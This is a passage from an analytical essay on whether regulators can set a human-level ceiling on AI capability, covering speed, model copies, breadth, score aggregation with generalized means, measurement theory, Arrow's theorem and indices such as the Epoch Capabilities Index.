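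Their argument creates a difficulty for the regulator, however, because no person can do some useful tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its chemical sequence, whereas people usually need laboratory work to find it. If the list includes that task with a human score of zero, AlphaFold exceeds the ceiling by getting one protein right. Leaving out every task that people can't do would permit AlphaFold, but it would also leave AI systems free to develop any harmful ability that people lack. The z-score does not help, because if everyone scores zero, the standard deviation is also zero, and the formula divides by it. Morris and colleagues recognise this problem. Clipping the result does not solve it, because any success would then receive the maximum score.

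Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish between what a system can already do and what it can learn to do, and they would judge AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. A ceiling based on a list of existing skills would not account for learning speed, so a system that scored below people when tested could comply with the ceiling and then learn enough to exceed it within days. Goldfeder and colleagues do not want a ceiling, however. They think AI should aim for superhuman performance in specialised fields.

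### Human-level skills at superhuman speed

An AI system that exactly matches people on every ability on a regulator's list might still be worse than a person overall, because it might not combine its skills. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) gives an example involving chess endgames and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Claude Code is very good at programming and had loaded software that could check whether its proposed chess positions were valid, but it didn't use the software for that and stuck with a strategy that kept failing. The paper attributes this to weak metacognition and inflexible thinking, though it concedes that a newer model might not make the same mistake.

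The system might also be much stronger than a person in ways the list doesn't measure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described two forms of superintelligence that differ from a mind that is better in quality. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today. A speed superintelligence would score at human level on a test that measured only quality.

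The cognitive lists treat speed differently. Burnell and colleagues do not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they recommend measuring it in every area. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains. GPT-5 scored only 3 out of 10 for speed, which makes it look slower than an educated adult. It earned full points for its speed in reading, writing and arithmetic, and lost the rest in areas such as reaction time and using a mouse, partly because it was slow with images and sound.

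A system that reads as fast as an educated adult, though, gets the same full points for reading speed as one that reads thousands of times faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, that current language models can take in several books in seconds. An adult who reads 250 words a minute needs six hours for a 90,000-word book. A model that takes five seconds is over 4,000 times faster, but that would not count as exceeding human level on either cognitive list.

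Genewein and colleagues cite the port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, as an example of what AI can now do. AI systems translated its roughly 500,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in under two weeks, which is more than 35,000 lines a day. If a good programmer could translate and check 1,000 lines a day (an invented and generous figure), the job would have taken one person two years of working days, or a team of 36 two weeks without a day off. Even if the AI systems' code was no better than the programmer's, they would have far exceeded a human-level ceiling on the amount of work done in a day, though not one on code quality. The line count does not show how many copies of a model took part or how much people guided them, so this case can't separate speed from numbers.

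### Many copies of one expert

Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including what it has learned. Training a second human expert takes years, while starting a second copy of a model takes only more computing power. Human apprentices have to learn each skill for themselves, but Genewein and colleagues add that AI copies can share experience in a form each can learn from directly, so one copy's practice can benefit all the others.

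Genewein and colleagues set a high bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so perhaps ten times faster. Numbers alone could supply the labour. Ten thousand experts working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 200 million hours. A copy that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year, so matching their hours in a single year would take

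$$\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{8{,}760}\approx 22{,}800$$

copies of a system that was no better or faster than one expert. Dividing the work among them might be harder than running them. Waiting also sets a limit, because if a tenth of the project consists of experiments that nobody can hurry, ten years of work will still take at least one year.

A developer might reach that number quite soon. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of about 3. Together these increase effective computing power 11.25 times a year, which they round down to ten. A developer that could run 100 expert-level copies today and used all the growth to run more would have 22,800 in under two and a half years. If spending stayed flat and the cost per copy fell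 by a factor of four a year, it would take just under four years. They warn that these rates are uncertain and that companies may need the extra computing power for larger models or for research. Still, a ceiling on each copy's ability does not limit what all the copies can do together.

Copies also help with hard problems, although less than a crowd of different people would. Suppose that a model solves 40% of the problems in a set. If their failures were independent, as assumed earlier for panels of people, at least one of ten copies would solve a given problem 99.4% of the time. But copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose instead that the model can never solve 40% of the problems and solves each of the others two times in three. One copy still solves 40% on average, but ten together reach only

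$$0.6\left(1-\left(\tfrac13\right)^{10}\right)\approx 60\%.$$

Someone also has to recognise the right answer among ten attempts. That is easy when a computer can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof written in Lean, and much harder with an essay or a business plan. Running many copies therefore helps most in the fields where AI is already strongest, which makes the capabilities of a large group of copies more uneven than those of a single copy.

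### An expert in every field

A system could also exceed people through breadth, without outperforming the experts at any single task. A ceiling set at expert level in each field would allow one system to be an expert in all of them. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at this level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

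If there were forty fields and each took five years to learn (both figures invented), a person would need 200 years to master them all. An AI system that had mastered all forty could combine any two. That makes 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs, many of which might have no human expert. Combining fields could lead to useful discoveries, since a chemist may not know that a mathematician has already solved her problem.

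An AI system that combines several kinds of expertise could also make crime easier. A harmful project that needs a biologist, a programmer and a shipping expert usually needs three people, and any one of them may refuse or go to the police. A system with all three skills would remove the need for accomplices, even if it knew no more biology than the biologist.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that, with finite resources, a system that concentrates on one task should outperform one spread over many, which is a reason to expect that broad systems will not dominate. They may be right about which system performs best, but this does little to reduce the risk here, because the broad system only has to match an ordinary expert in each field.

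### Tools that cover a weakness

A system can also work around a low score on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create "a brittle illusion of general capability". For example, models that misremember facts use a search engine. Models that cannot store new memories rely on very long context windows (the amount of text a model can consider at once), so a programmer can paste an entire codebase into each session. But long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and do not work well for projects that need weeks of accumulated experience.

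Burnell and colleagues would instead test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if using a calculator made a person more intelligent. They also note that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can look up the answer, so they would give the same tools to the people whose scores set the human baseline.

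Someone who wants to know how close a model is to a human mind should discount the workarounds, because they hide a real difference. A regulator who wants to limit harm should count them, for the same reason that she should test a system with the best available harness. Counting them could raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 71% without any change to the model. GPT-5 lost four points for making up facts and ten for failing to store memories, and a grader might accept that search had fixed the first problem and a file of saved notes had fixed the second.

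## Can many scores be combined into one ceiling?

After a regulator has chosen and measured a reference population and settled on a list of abilities, she still has a separate score for each ability of each system. To reach a single verdict, she needs a rule for combining these scores, and her choice of rule can determine the verdict. The most common rules all belong to one mathematical family.

### One formula for many averages

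Let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be a system's scores, all above zero. Their generalized mean with exponent $p$ is

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. With $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is $n$ divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. As $p$ falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score, and as $p$ rises without limit, it approaches the highest.

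If all the scores are equal, the combined score is the same at every exponent $p$. If they are uneven, it rises with $p$. The table applies the formula to the invented system that scores 95 in mathematics, 60 in reading and 25 in visual puzzles. The typical adult scores 60 in all three, so the adult's combined score is 60 at every exponent.

| Exponent $p$ | Usual name | System's result | Compared with the adult's 60 |
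|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | Minimum | 25 | Below |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 44.6 | Below |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 52.2 | Below |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 60 | Equal |
| 2 | | 66.5 | Above |
| 10 | | 85.2 | Above |
| $+\infty$ | Maximum | 95 | Above |

The exponent determines how much strong scores can make up for weak ones. Under the arithmetic mean, the 35 extra points in mathematics exactly offset the 35 missing points in puzzles. Lowering the exponent gives weak scores more influence on the result.

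Even with a high exponent, a high score in one ability can partly make up for low scores in others. Suppose people score $h$ in each of $n$ abilities and a system scores zero in all but one. The system can score up to $n^{1/p}h$ in that ability before its generalized mean exceeds $h$. With ten abilities, this limit is ten times the human score under the arithmetic mean and 1.26 times with $p=10$. On a list as long as ESCO's 14,000 skills, $p=10$ would allow 2.6 times the human score, so a longer list needs a higher exponent to keep the same limit.

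### GPT-5 at 58%, 16% and 24%

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied this family to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5. He objects that an arithmetic mean lets a system look general while it fails completely at something essential, such as forming new memories. His own measure is the average of $M_p$ over all exponents from −1 to 1:

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}M_p\,dp.$$

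| | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-1$ | Fourati's averaged measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The 58% is one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' published table, but the difference hardly matters here. GPT-5's zero for storing memories matters much more, because a single zero makes a geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces it with 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence.

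That stand-in largely decides the result. The product of GPT-5's nine other published scores, as fractions of 1, is 0.0072576. If $\varepsilon$ is the stand-in, the geometric mean is

$$(0.0072576\times\varepsilon)^{1/10}.$$

The combined score is about 15% with a stand-in of $\varepsilon=0.000001$ and about 31% with $\varepsilon=0.001$. Each thousandfold increase in the stand-in doubles the score, because the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2. A tester who argued that a hundred-question test cannot detect anything below 1% would use 0.01 and get 39%. The result also depends on the scale: Fourati's main formula takes scores from 0 to 100, where a stand-in of 0.000001 gives only about 10%. His 16% follows if the scores run from 0 to 1.

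The averaged measure is steadier because it includes exponents near 1, at which a zero lowers the result only slightly. On the published scores, it is about 23% with the smaller stand-in and 28% with a stand-in of 0.001. But it still responds strongly to a single weakness. Fourati imagines a successor whose memory score rises from 0 to 30% while its other scores stay the same. On the published scores, this change would raise the arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 15% to 54%.

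Fourati argues that his measure fits other evidence better than the arithmetic mean does. His measure gives GPT-5 24%, while the arithmetic mean gives it 58%, and two versions of the model scored 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2. His measure gives GPT-4 7%, close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles a model solves and an average of ten domains are different quantities, and a test with easier puzzles would have matched the 58% instead. Fourati's more modest claim, that no single number, including his own, fully captures general intelligence, is easier to accept. He recommends publishing the arithmetic mean alongside measures that penalise imbalance.

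He also tried his method on 17 benchmark scores that Google DeepMind published for four models. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the arithmetic mean, 58.2 to 56.5, but loses by the geometric mean, 39.7 to 42.3. The reversal is caused by one test, ScreenSpot-Pro, which measures whether a model can locate things on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 on it and Claude scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 also leads by the geometric mean, 46.2 to 42.7.

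### When the list matters more than the mean

Whether AI appears to have passed people can also depend on which mean is used to combine the scores. On SuperGLUE, a set of English tasks, the leaderboard's arithmetic mean put Microsoft's DeBERTa model ahead of people, 90.3 to 89.8. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recalculated the scores using the geometric mean, which put people ahead, 88.7 to 87.6. They concluded that no system had yet reached human level.

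Their table of task scores suggests a different cause. The leaderboard averages eight tasks, but their geometric mean also includes two diagnostic tests, on which people did much better than DeBERTa. Calculating the arithmetic and geometric means with and without those tests separates the effect of the averaging method from the effect of the added tests.

| | Eight tasks, arithmetic | Eight tasks, geometric | Ten tasks, arithmetic | Ten tasks, geometric |
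|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.4 | 88.7 |
| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 | 87.6 |

DeBERTa has the higher average over eight tasks and people have the higher average over ten, whichever type of mean is used. When scores are this close together, the different means are nearly equal, so the leader depends on which tasks are included. The choice of mean matters when a system scores very low on some task, as GPT-5.1 did on ScreenSpot-Pro.

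### A weakness can hide a strength

Fourati chose his exponents to test whether a system has reached general intelligence. A single failure should count heavily in such a test, so he averages over exponents no higher than 1. These exponents suit a ceiling poorly, because one very low score can offset many high ones. A system with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories would get 25% by his geometric mean, which would keep it under almost any ceiling stated in those terms. The harmonic mean is even less suitable. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, a guide to averaging measurements of computer performance, points out that if ten values start out equal and one grows without limit, their harmonic mean rises by at most 11%. An AI system could therefore become superhuman at one skill, by any margin, with little effect on its combined score.

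Two systems with the same average score can have very different abilities, and whether a ceiling distinguishes them depends on its rule. In z-scores, where 0 is the human average, hypothetical system A scores (+3, +3, 0, −2, −4) in five abilities and hypothetical system B scores 0 in all five, so both average 0. Under an "any ability" rule, a system breaks the ceiling if it exceeds people in at least one ability, so A breaks it and B does not. Under an "all abilities" rule, a system must exceed people in every ability to break the ceiling, so both comply.

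A ceiling on the average treats A and B the same, and it gives bad results when A changes. If A's developer raises its weakest ability from −4 to 0, the level of an average person, the average rises to +0.8 and A breaks the ceiling, although neither of its great strengths has grown. But if the strengths grow to +5 while the weakest ability falls to −8, the profile is (+5, +5, 0, −2, −8), the average is still 0 and A complies. A developer whose system is slightly over the ceiling could comply by making it worse at spelling.

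The mean z-score goes wrong because it equals a system's excess minus its shortfall. The excess is the average of the system's z-scores, with negative scores counted as 0. The shortfall is the average amount by which its z-scores fall below 0, with positive scores counted as 0.

| Profile | Mean | Excess | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (+3, +3, 0, −2, −4) | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
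| A with its weakest ability raised: (+3, +3, 0, −2, +1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| A with stronger peaks and a deeper valley: (+5, +5, 0, −2, −8) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An employer who wants to hand over a whole job should look at the shortfall, and a regulator worried about harm should look at the excess. Clipping the z-scores at 3, as in the jaggedness index, turns both A and the version with stronger peaks into (+3, +3, 0, −2, −3), so the regulator can no longer tell them apart.

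Since one weak ability can block a harmful project that needs several, a more careful rule would list the dangerous projects, score each by the weakest ability it needs, and take the highest of those scores. A scores +3 on a project that needs its first two abilities and −4 on one that needs the first and last. The rule forbids A because of its score on the first project. This rule would be hard to apply because the regulator would have to know every dangerous project and the abilities each one needs.

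It also assumes that the system works alone. If a user of average ability handles whatever A does badly, the pair has the profile (+3, +3, 0, 0, 0), which keeps A's strengths without its weaknesses. This is a good reason not to let weaknesses offset strengths in a ceiling, at least for systems that people can use as assistants.

### How the choice of people can reverse a ranking

A regulator could divide each score by the human score and average the ratios instead of using z-scores. This is easier to explain, since 1 means "as good as people" and 2 means "twice as good", but the ranking of two systems can then depend on which people they are compared with.

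Suppose that system X scores 60 and 30 in two abilities and system Y scores 40 and 50. Typical people score 20 and 10. Dividing the systems' scores by theirs gives X ratios of 3 and 3, which average 3, and Y ratios of 2 and 5, which average 3.5, so Y leads. Experts score 25 and 50. Dividing by their scores instead gives X ratios of 2.4 and 0.6, which average 1.5, and Y ratios of 1.6 and 1, which average 1.3, so X leads.

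Dividing a system's score on each ability by a human score gives more weight to abilities where people score lower. With typical people as the baseline, the second ability counts double, which favours Y. With experts as the baseline, the first counts double, which favours X, even though neither system has changed.

| Average of the ratios | X, typical people | Y, typical people | X, experts | Y, experts |
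|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.00 | **3.50** | **1.50** | 1.30 |
| Geometric mean | 3.00 | **3.16** | 1.20 | **1.26** |
| Harmonic mean | **3.00** | 2.86 | 0.96 | **1.23** |

The harmonic mean also reverses the ranking, but in the opposite direction. The geometric mean keeps Y ahead by 5% in both cases, because dividing by the human scores divides both systems' geometric means by the same number. Nematallah gives this as a reason to distrust arithmetic and harmonic means of results divided by a baseline.

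Setting a ceiling, however, takes more than ranking two systems. X's geometric mean is 3 times the typical person's but only 1.2 times the expert's, so its distance from the limit still depends on the reference population. The choice of mean can also determine whether X complies. If the limit is the expert level, X exceeds it by the arithmetic mean (1.50) but not by the harmonic mean (0.96).

Switching to z-scores would not remove the problem. X is 20 points ahead of Y in the first ability and 20 behind in the second, so X has the higher mean z-score whenever people's scores vary less in the first ability than in the second. Specialists in the first ability could easily vary less in it than the general public does, so changing the population could again reverse the order.

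To avoid such accidents, Nematallah advises starting from the quantity one cares about. He distinguishes a mean that estimates a typical value, such as the average of several timings of the same program, from a mean used as a score for ranking. The second kind must be chosen to fit the goal. To find the computer that finishes a series of jobs soonest, for example, one should add up the times, even if a different mean describes the data better. If equal percentage improvements matter equally, one should use the geometric mean.

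He shows that the choice of mean has practical effects in a comparison of more than 9,000 machines. One machine had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than another, but the other's harmonic mean was 19% higher, so a buyer using the wrong mean could choose the less suitable machine.

A safety ceiling is presumably meant to limit the harm a system could do. Nobody has a formula that turns scores in mathematics, reading and puzzles into expected harm, so a regulator cannot work out which mean to use, as a computer buyer can. She can at least rule out any mean that falls when a harmless skill gets worse and a dangerous one stays the same.

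### Which calculations the scores allow

It may not even make sense to add up such scores. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers can represent, sorts scales by how much information they carry. As *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022) explains, an ordinal scale gives only an order, as when judges rank cakes. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also have meaning. On a ratio scale, such as length, so do ratios. According to S. S. Stevens, the psychologist who introduced this classification, a scale that would serve its purpose just as well with its values squared or cubed is not even an interval scale.

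A statement is "meaningful" in this theory if its truth does not depend on which permitted version of the scale one uses. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on information retrieval, the science behind search engines, gives the example that if the median temperature is 4 °C in both Paris and Rome, it is 39.2 °F in both. An ordinal scale permits any change to the values that preserves their order. Such a change does not affect whether a claim about medians is true, but it may affect whether a claim about averages is.

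The system with scores of 95, 60 and 25 shows how a ceiling can fail this test. Its average equals the typical adult's 60. Squaring every score before averaging puts the system above the ceiling, at 4,417 to the adult's 3,600, while taking square roots puts it below, at 7.50 to 7.75. Neither operation changes who is better at anything. Averaging the squares also produces the same ranking as a generalized mean with $p=2$, so the choice of exponent is partly a choice about how far apart scores are.

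The choice of scale also matters when scores are percentages of questions answered correctly, because moving from 85% to 95% on a test may take much more ability than moving from 50% to 60%. Statisticians often use the logarithm of the odds instead, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ for a success rate $q$, which spreads out the scores near 0% and 100%. On that scale the system averages 0.75, equivalent to a success rate of 68%, and the typical adult averages 0.41, equivalent to 60%. The system is therefore above the ceiling on this scale, although it met the ceiling exactly when the regulator averaged percentages.

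*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the same classification to AI. Its example of an interval scale is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory, which estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together from their right and wrong answers. The paper leaves open whether any ordering of systems holds up when one beats another on some tasks but not on others, as is normal for jagged systems.

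The "any ability" and "all abilities" rules pass the test of meaningfulness. Squaring both the system's mathematics score of 95 and the adult's score of 60 still leaves the system ahead. These rules only need to order scores within each ability, without comparing mathematics to puzzles. However, they cannot measure how far above people a system is.

Measurement theory shows that a ceiling set by averaging ordinal scores depends on a decision about spacing that cannot be derived from the scores themselves. This does not prove that averages are useless, and researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the theory, as the reply to Moffat shows. A regulator could defend a decision about spacing by arguing, for example, that a point in mathematics and a point in reading add equally to the risk. Most benchmarks average the percentages. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*,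 write that this practice follows "unspoken utilitarian principles", in that it adds up gains and losses regardless of where they fall.

### What Arrow's theorem proves about benchmarks

Voting seems to offer a way around the problem of units. Each ability could "vote" for whichever system does better at it, and the votes would not depend on how far apart the scores are. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that such methods have limits of their own. Suppose that at least two voters each rank at least three options, and that a rule turns their rankings into a collective one. No rule can satisfy all of the following conditions:

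- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a coherent ranking, without cycles.
- If every voter ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- No single voter always decides the outcome.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) treat the models on a leaderboard as the options and the metrics as the voters. They studied 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. They found cycles like this one in 51 of the 57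 subjects.

A cycle can involve the human baseline as well. Suppose people score 50 in each of three abilities, system P scores 40, 90 and 30, and system Q scores 30, 70 and 60. A regulator bans any system that beats people in most abilities. This bans Q, which beats people in the second and third abilities, but allows P, which beats them only in the second. Yet P is stronger than Q by the same standard, because it beats Q in the first and second abilities.

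Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but then the order of two models can depend on whether a third is included. When Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2, a less accurate model, to a ranking of 15 models on world history, Claude 3 Opus dropped from just above GPT-3.5 to just below it. Similar changes occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

If a ceiling compared average ranks, a system could become illegal because its competitors released new models. Suppose that system S beats people in mathematics and loses to them in reading and puzzles. Its ranks are 1, 2 and 2, and the people's are 2, 1 and 1, so S has the worse average rank and complies. Two other companies then release models that rank between S and people in mathematics and below both in reading and puzzles. S still has ranks of 1, 2 and 2, but the people's are now 4, 1 and 1, so S has the better average rank and breaks the ceiling.

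Some benchmarks may avoid these problems, because Arrow's theorem covers only rules that have to work for every possible combination of rankings, and Gordienko and colleagues note that real metrics produce only some combinations. They therefore look for patterns that rule out cycles. One is "single-peakedness", which means the models can be lined up, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each metric has one best point on the line and gets steadily worse on either side. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then always gives a coherent ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions.

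Majority voting gave a coherent ranking in 94% of the cases examined, compared with 67% when the rankings were generated at random. The result depended heavily on how similar the metrics were. The ranking was always coherent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. On a separate collection of 80 datasets, only 40 had a coherent ranking, although one model still beat all its rivals in 21 of the other 40. Abilities as different as mathematics and visual puzzles may behave more like the mixed sets of metrics than like three measures of accuracy, but these experiments did not test that.

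Arrow's theorem also has limited implications for a ceiling, for two reasons. First, a ceiling needs only a pass or a fail, not a full ranking. If the regulator compares one system with one human baseline, there are only two options, and the theorem requires at least three. The "any ability" rule doesn't depend on other systems' scores, so a competitor's release can't change the result. Second, the theorem applies to rules that use only rankings. An average uses the sizes of the scores, so it can avoid cycles and keep third systems from affecting a comparison between two others. But to average the scores, the regulator needs a common unit for all the abilities, and choosing one means making the decision about spacing that measurement theory does not settle.

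An average also depends on how the tests are divided, even when only one system is scored. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. If a regulator split the mathematics test in two, the average of the system with scores of 95, 60 and 25 would rise from 60 to (95 + 95 + 60 + 25)/4 = 68.75, above a ceiling of 60. Its highest and lowest scores would stay the same.

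### Scores that stop at 100%

All these rules assume that the scores can show when a system is better than people. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores cannot, because each domain is capped at full marks. They write that current AI systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than well-educated adults, but the total does not reflect this.

A generalized mean never exceeds the highest score, so no exponent can recover the missing information. Even the maximum, the strictest rule for a ceiling, puts GPT-5 at exactly 100%.

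If the cap were removed, a small change in the human score could decide whether a system is legal. Suppose the regulator replaces the mathematics test with 100 much harder problems, of which the reference group solves one and GPT-5 solves ten (invented figures). GPT-5's mathematics score is then ten times the human score, or 1,000%. Its other nine domain scores add up to 470%, so its average is (470 + 1,000)/10 = 147%, and it breaks a ceiling of 100% despite having no long-term memory. If the reference group had solved two problems, GPT-5's mathematics score would be 500%, its average would be 97%, and it would comply. Tests hard enough to show how far a system exceeds people are prone to this because people solve so few of the problems.

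## Do AI abilities rise together closely enough for one index to work?

The choice of weights and means would matter much less if all of a system's abilities rose in step. If any model that beat another at mathematics also beat it at reading and puzzles, every sensible average would rank the models in the same order, and a regulator could watch one number instead of dozens. AI abilities do largely rise together, but a human-level ceiling also requires placing people on the same scale, which is much harder.

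### The pattern in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that one underlying quantity, $g$ or general intelligence, explained this. Later researchers found the same positive correlations across many sets of tests, populations and cultures.

Factor analysis tries to recover such hidden quantities from test scores. In the simplest version, the score of person $j$ on test $i$, in standard deviations from the average, is

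$$x_{ij}=\lambda_i\,g_j+e_{ij},$$

where $g_j$ is the person's general ability, $\lambda_i$ (the test's "loading") is how strongly the test depends on it, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. If those leftovers are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Researchers work backwards from the correlations to the loadings.

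Principal component analysis, a related method, looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. If every pair of $n$ tests correlates at $r$, this first component captures a share of

$$\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

If ten abilities correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier calculation of how few people are above average at everything, one number can capture 55% of the variation in them. On real human tests, the share is typically 40–60%. A single score is therefore quite informative about a person, but it leaves out about half of what the tests measure.

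### A common factor among AI models

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models by treating each model as a person sitting a set of tests. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found a single general factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac published further evidence that capabilities are interrelated. In their subtitle, they ask whether the pattern indicates artificial general intelligence or "achievement", meaning what a test-taker has learned. In *Safetywashing*, also from 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many tests of AI safety mostly track general capability.

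Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress, has since compared how models rank on pairs of benchmarks that have at least five models in common. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. A model's rank in coding is therefore a fairly good guide to its rank in mathematics.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI points out. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate for the same reason, because both grow with age. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the level typical of its release date plus a quirk that is unrelated between the tests. If the typical levels have a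 standard deviation of $T$ and the quirks one of $E$, the correlation is

$$\frac{T^2}{T^2+E^2}.$$

If quirks are 5 points, models from many years might have $T=15$ and a correlation of 0.9, while models from a single year might have $T=5$ and a correlation of 0.5. A regulator deciding about a new model mostly needs the single-year correlation.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. He filled gaps in the data with estimates from similar models, which probably made the data look more regular than they are. The first component captured about half the variance, similar to the share for people. All of the main benchmarks had positive weights on it, between 0.19 and 0.30, so it looks like general capability.

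A second component was borderline statistically significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long, practical computer tasks but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Burnham called the component "Claudiness".

He describes two possible reasons why one component captures so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and that ability is the only thing a developer can raise. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models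 had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

A cap on the general index would restrain every ability in a deep world, but in a contingent world a developer close to the cap could shift its spending from vision to hacking, and the index might barely move.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is probably the best current attempt at a single number. It combines 41 benchmarks, and its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. That paper gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale, and predicts the score as

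$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The slope $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The paper estimates GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

A computer program finds the values that best reproduce the known scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of the tests, but models that took more than one link the tests together. If a model took both an old test and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new test is. This lets us compare models that took only the old test with models that took only the new one.

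The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no maximum value. It combines benchmarks of varying difficulty, so the harder ones can still distinguish between models that get nearly full marks on the easier ones. This avoids much of the problem caused by individual tests having maximum scores.

The single number also predicts benchmark scores well. On average, it explained 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25. It was less accurate where developers had specialised, predicting too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for several Claude models on GeoBench, which uses images.

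It is more doubtful that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability. Epoch AI says that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that the size of those intervals depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100.

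A ceiling on the index would have further problems. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its field. Its separate index for cyber abilities uses many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so a model could become much better at breaking into computers with little effect on its general score. Because the program fits all the data together, a new model's results can slightly change older models' scores, so a regulator would at least have to freeze one version of the index.

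### Does the index have a human anchor?

Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test. IQ scores are scaled so that a human population averages 100, but Epoch AI scales the ECI using two AI models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves". A model with an ECI of 130 is about as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the score doesn't show how the model compares with people.

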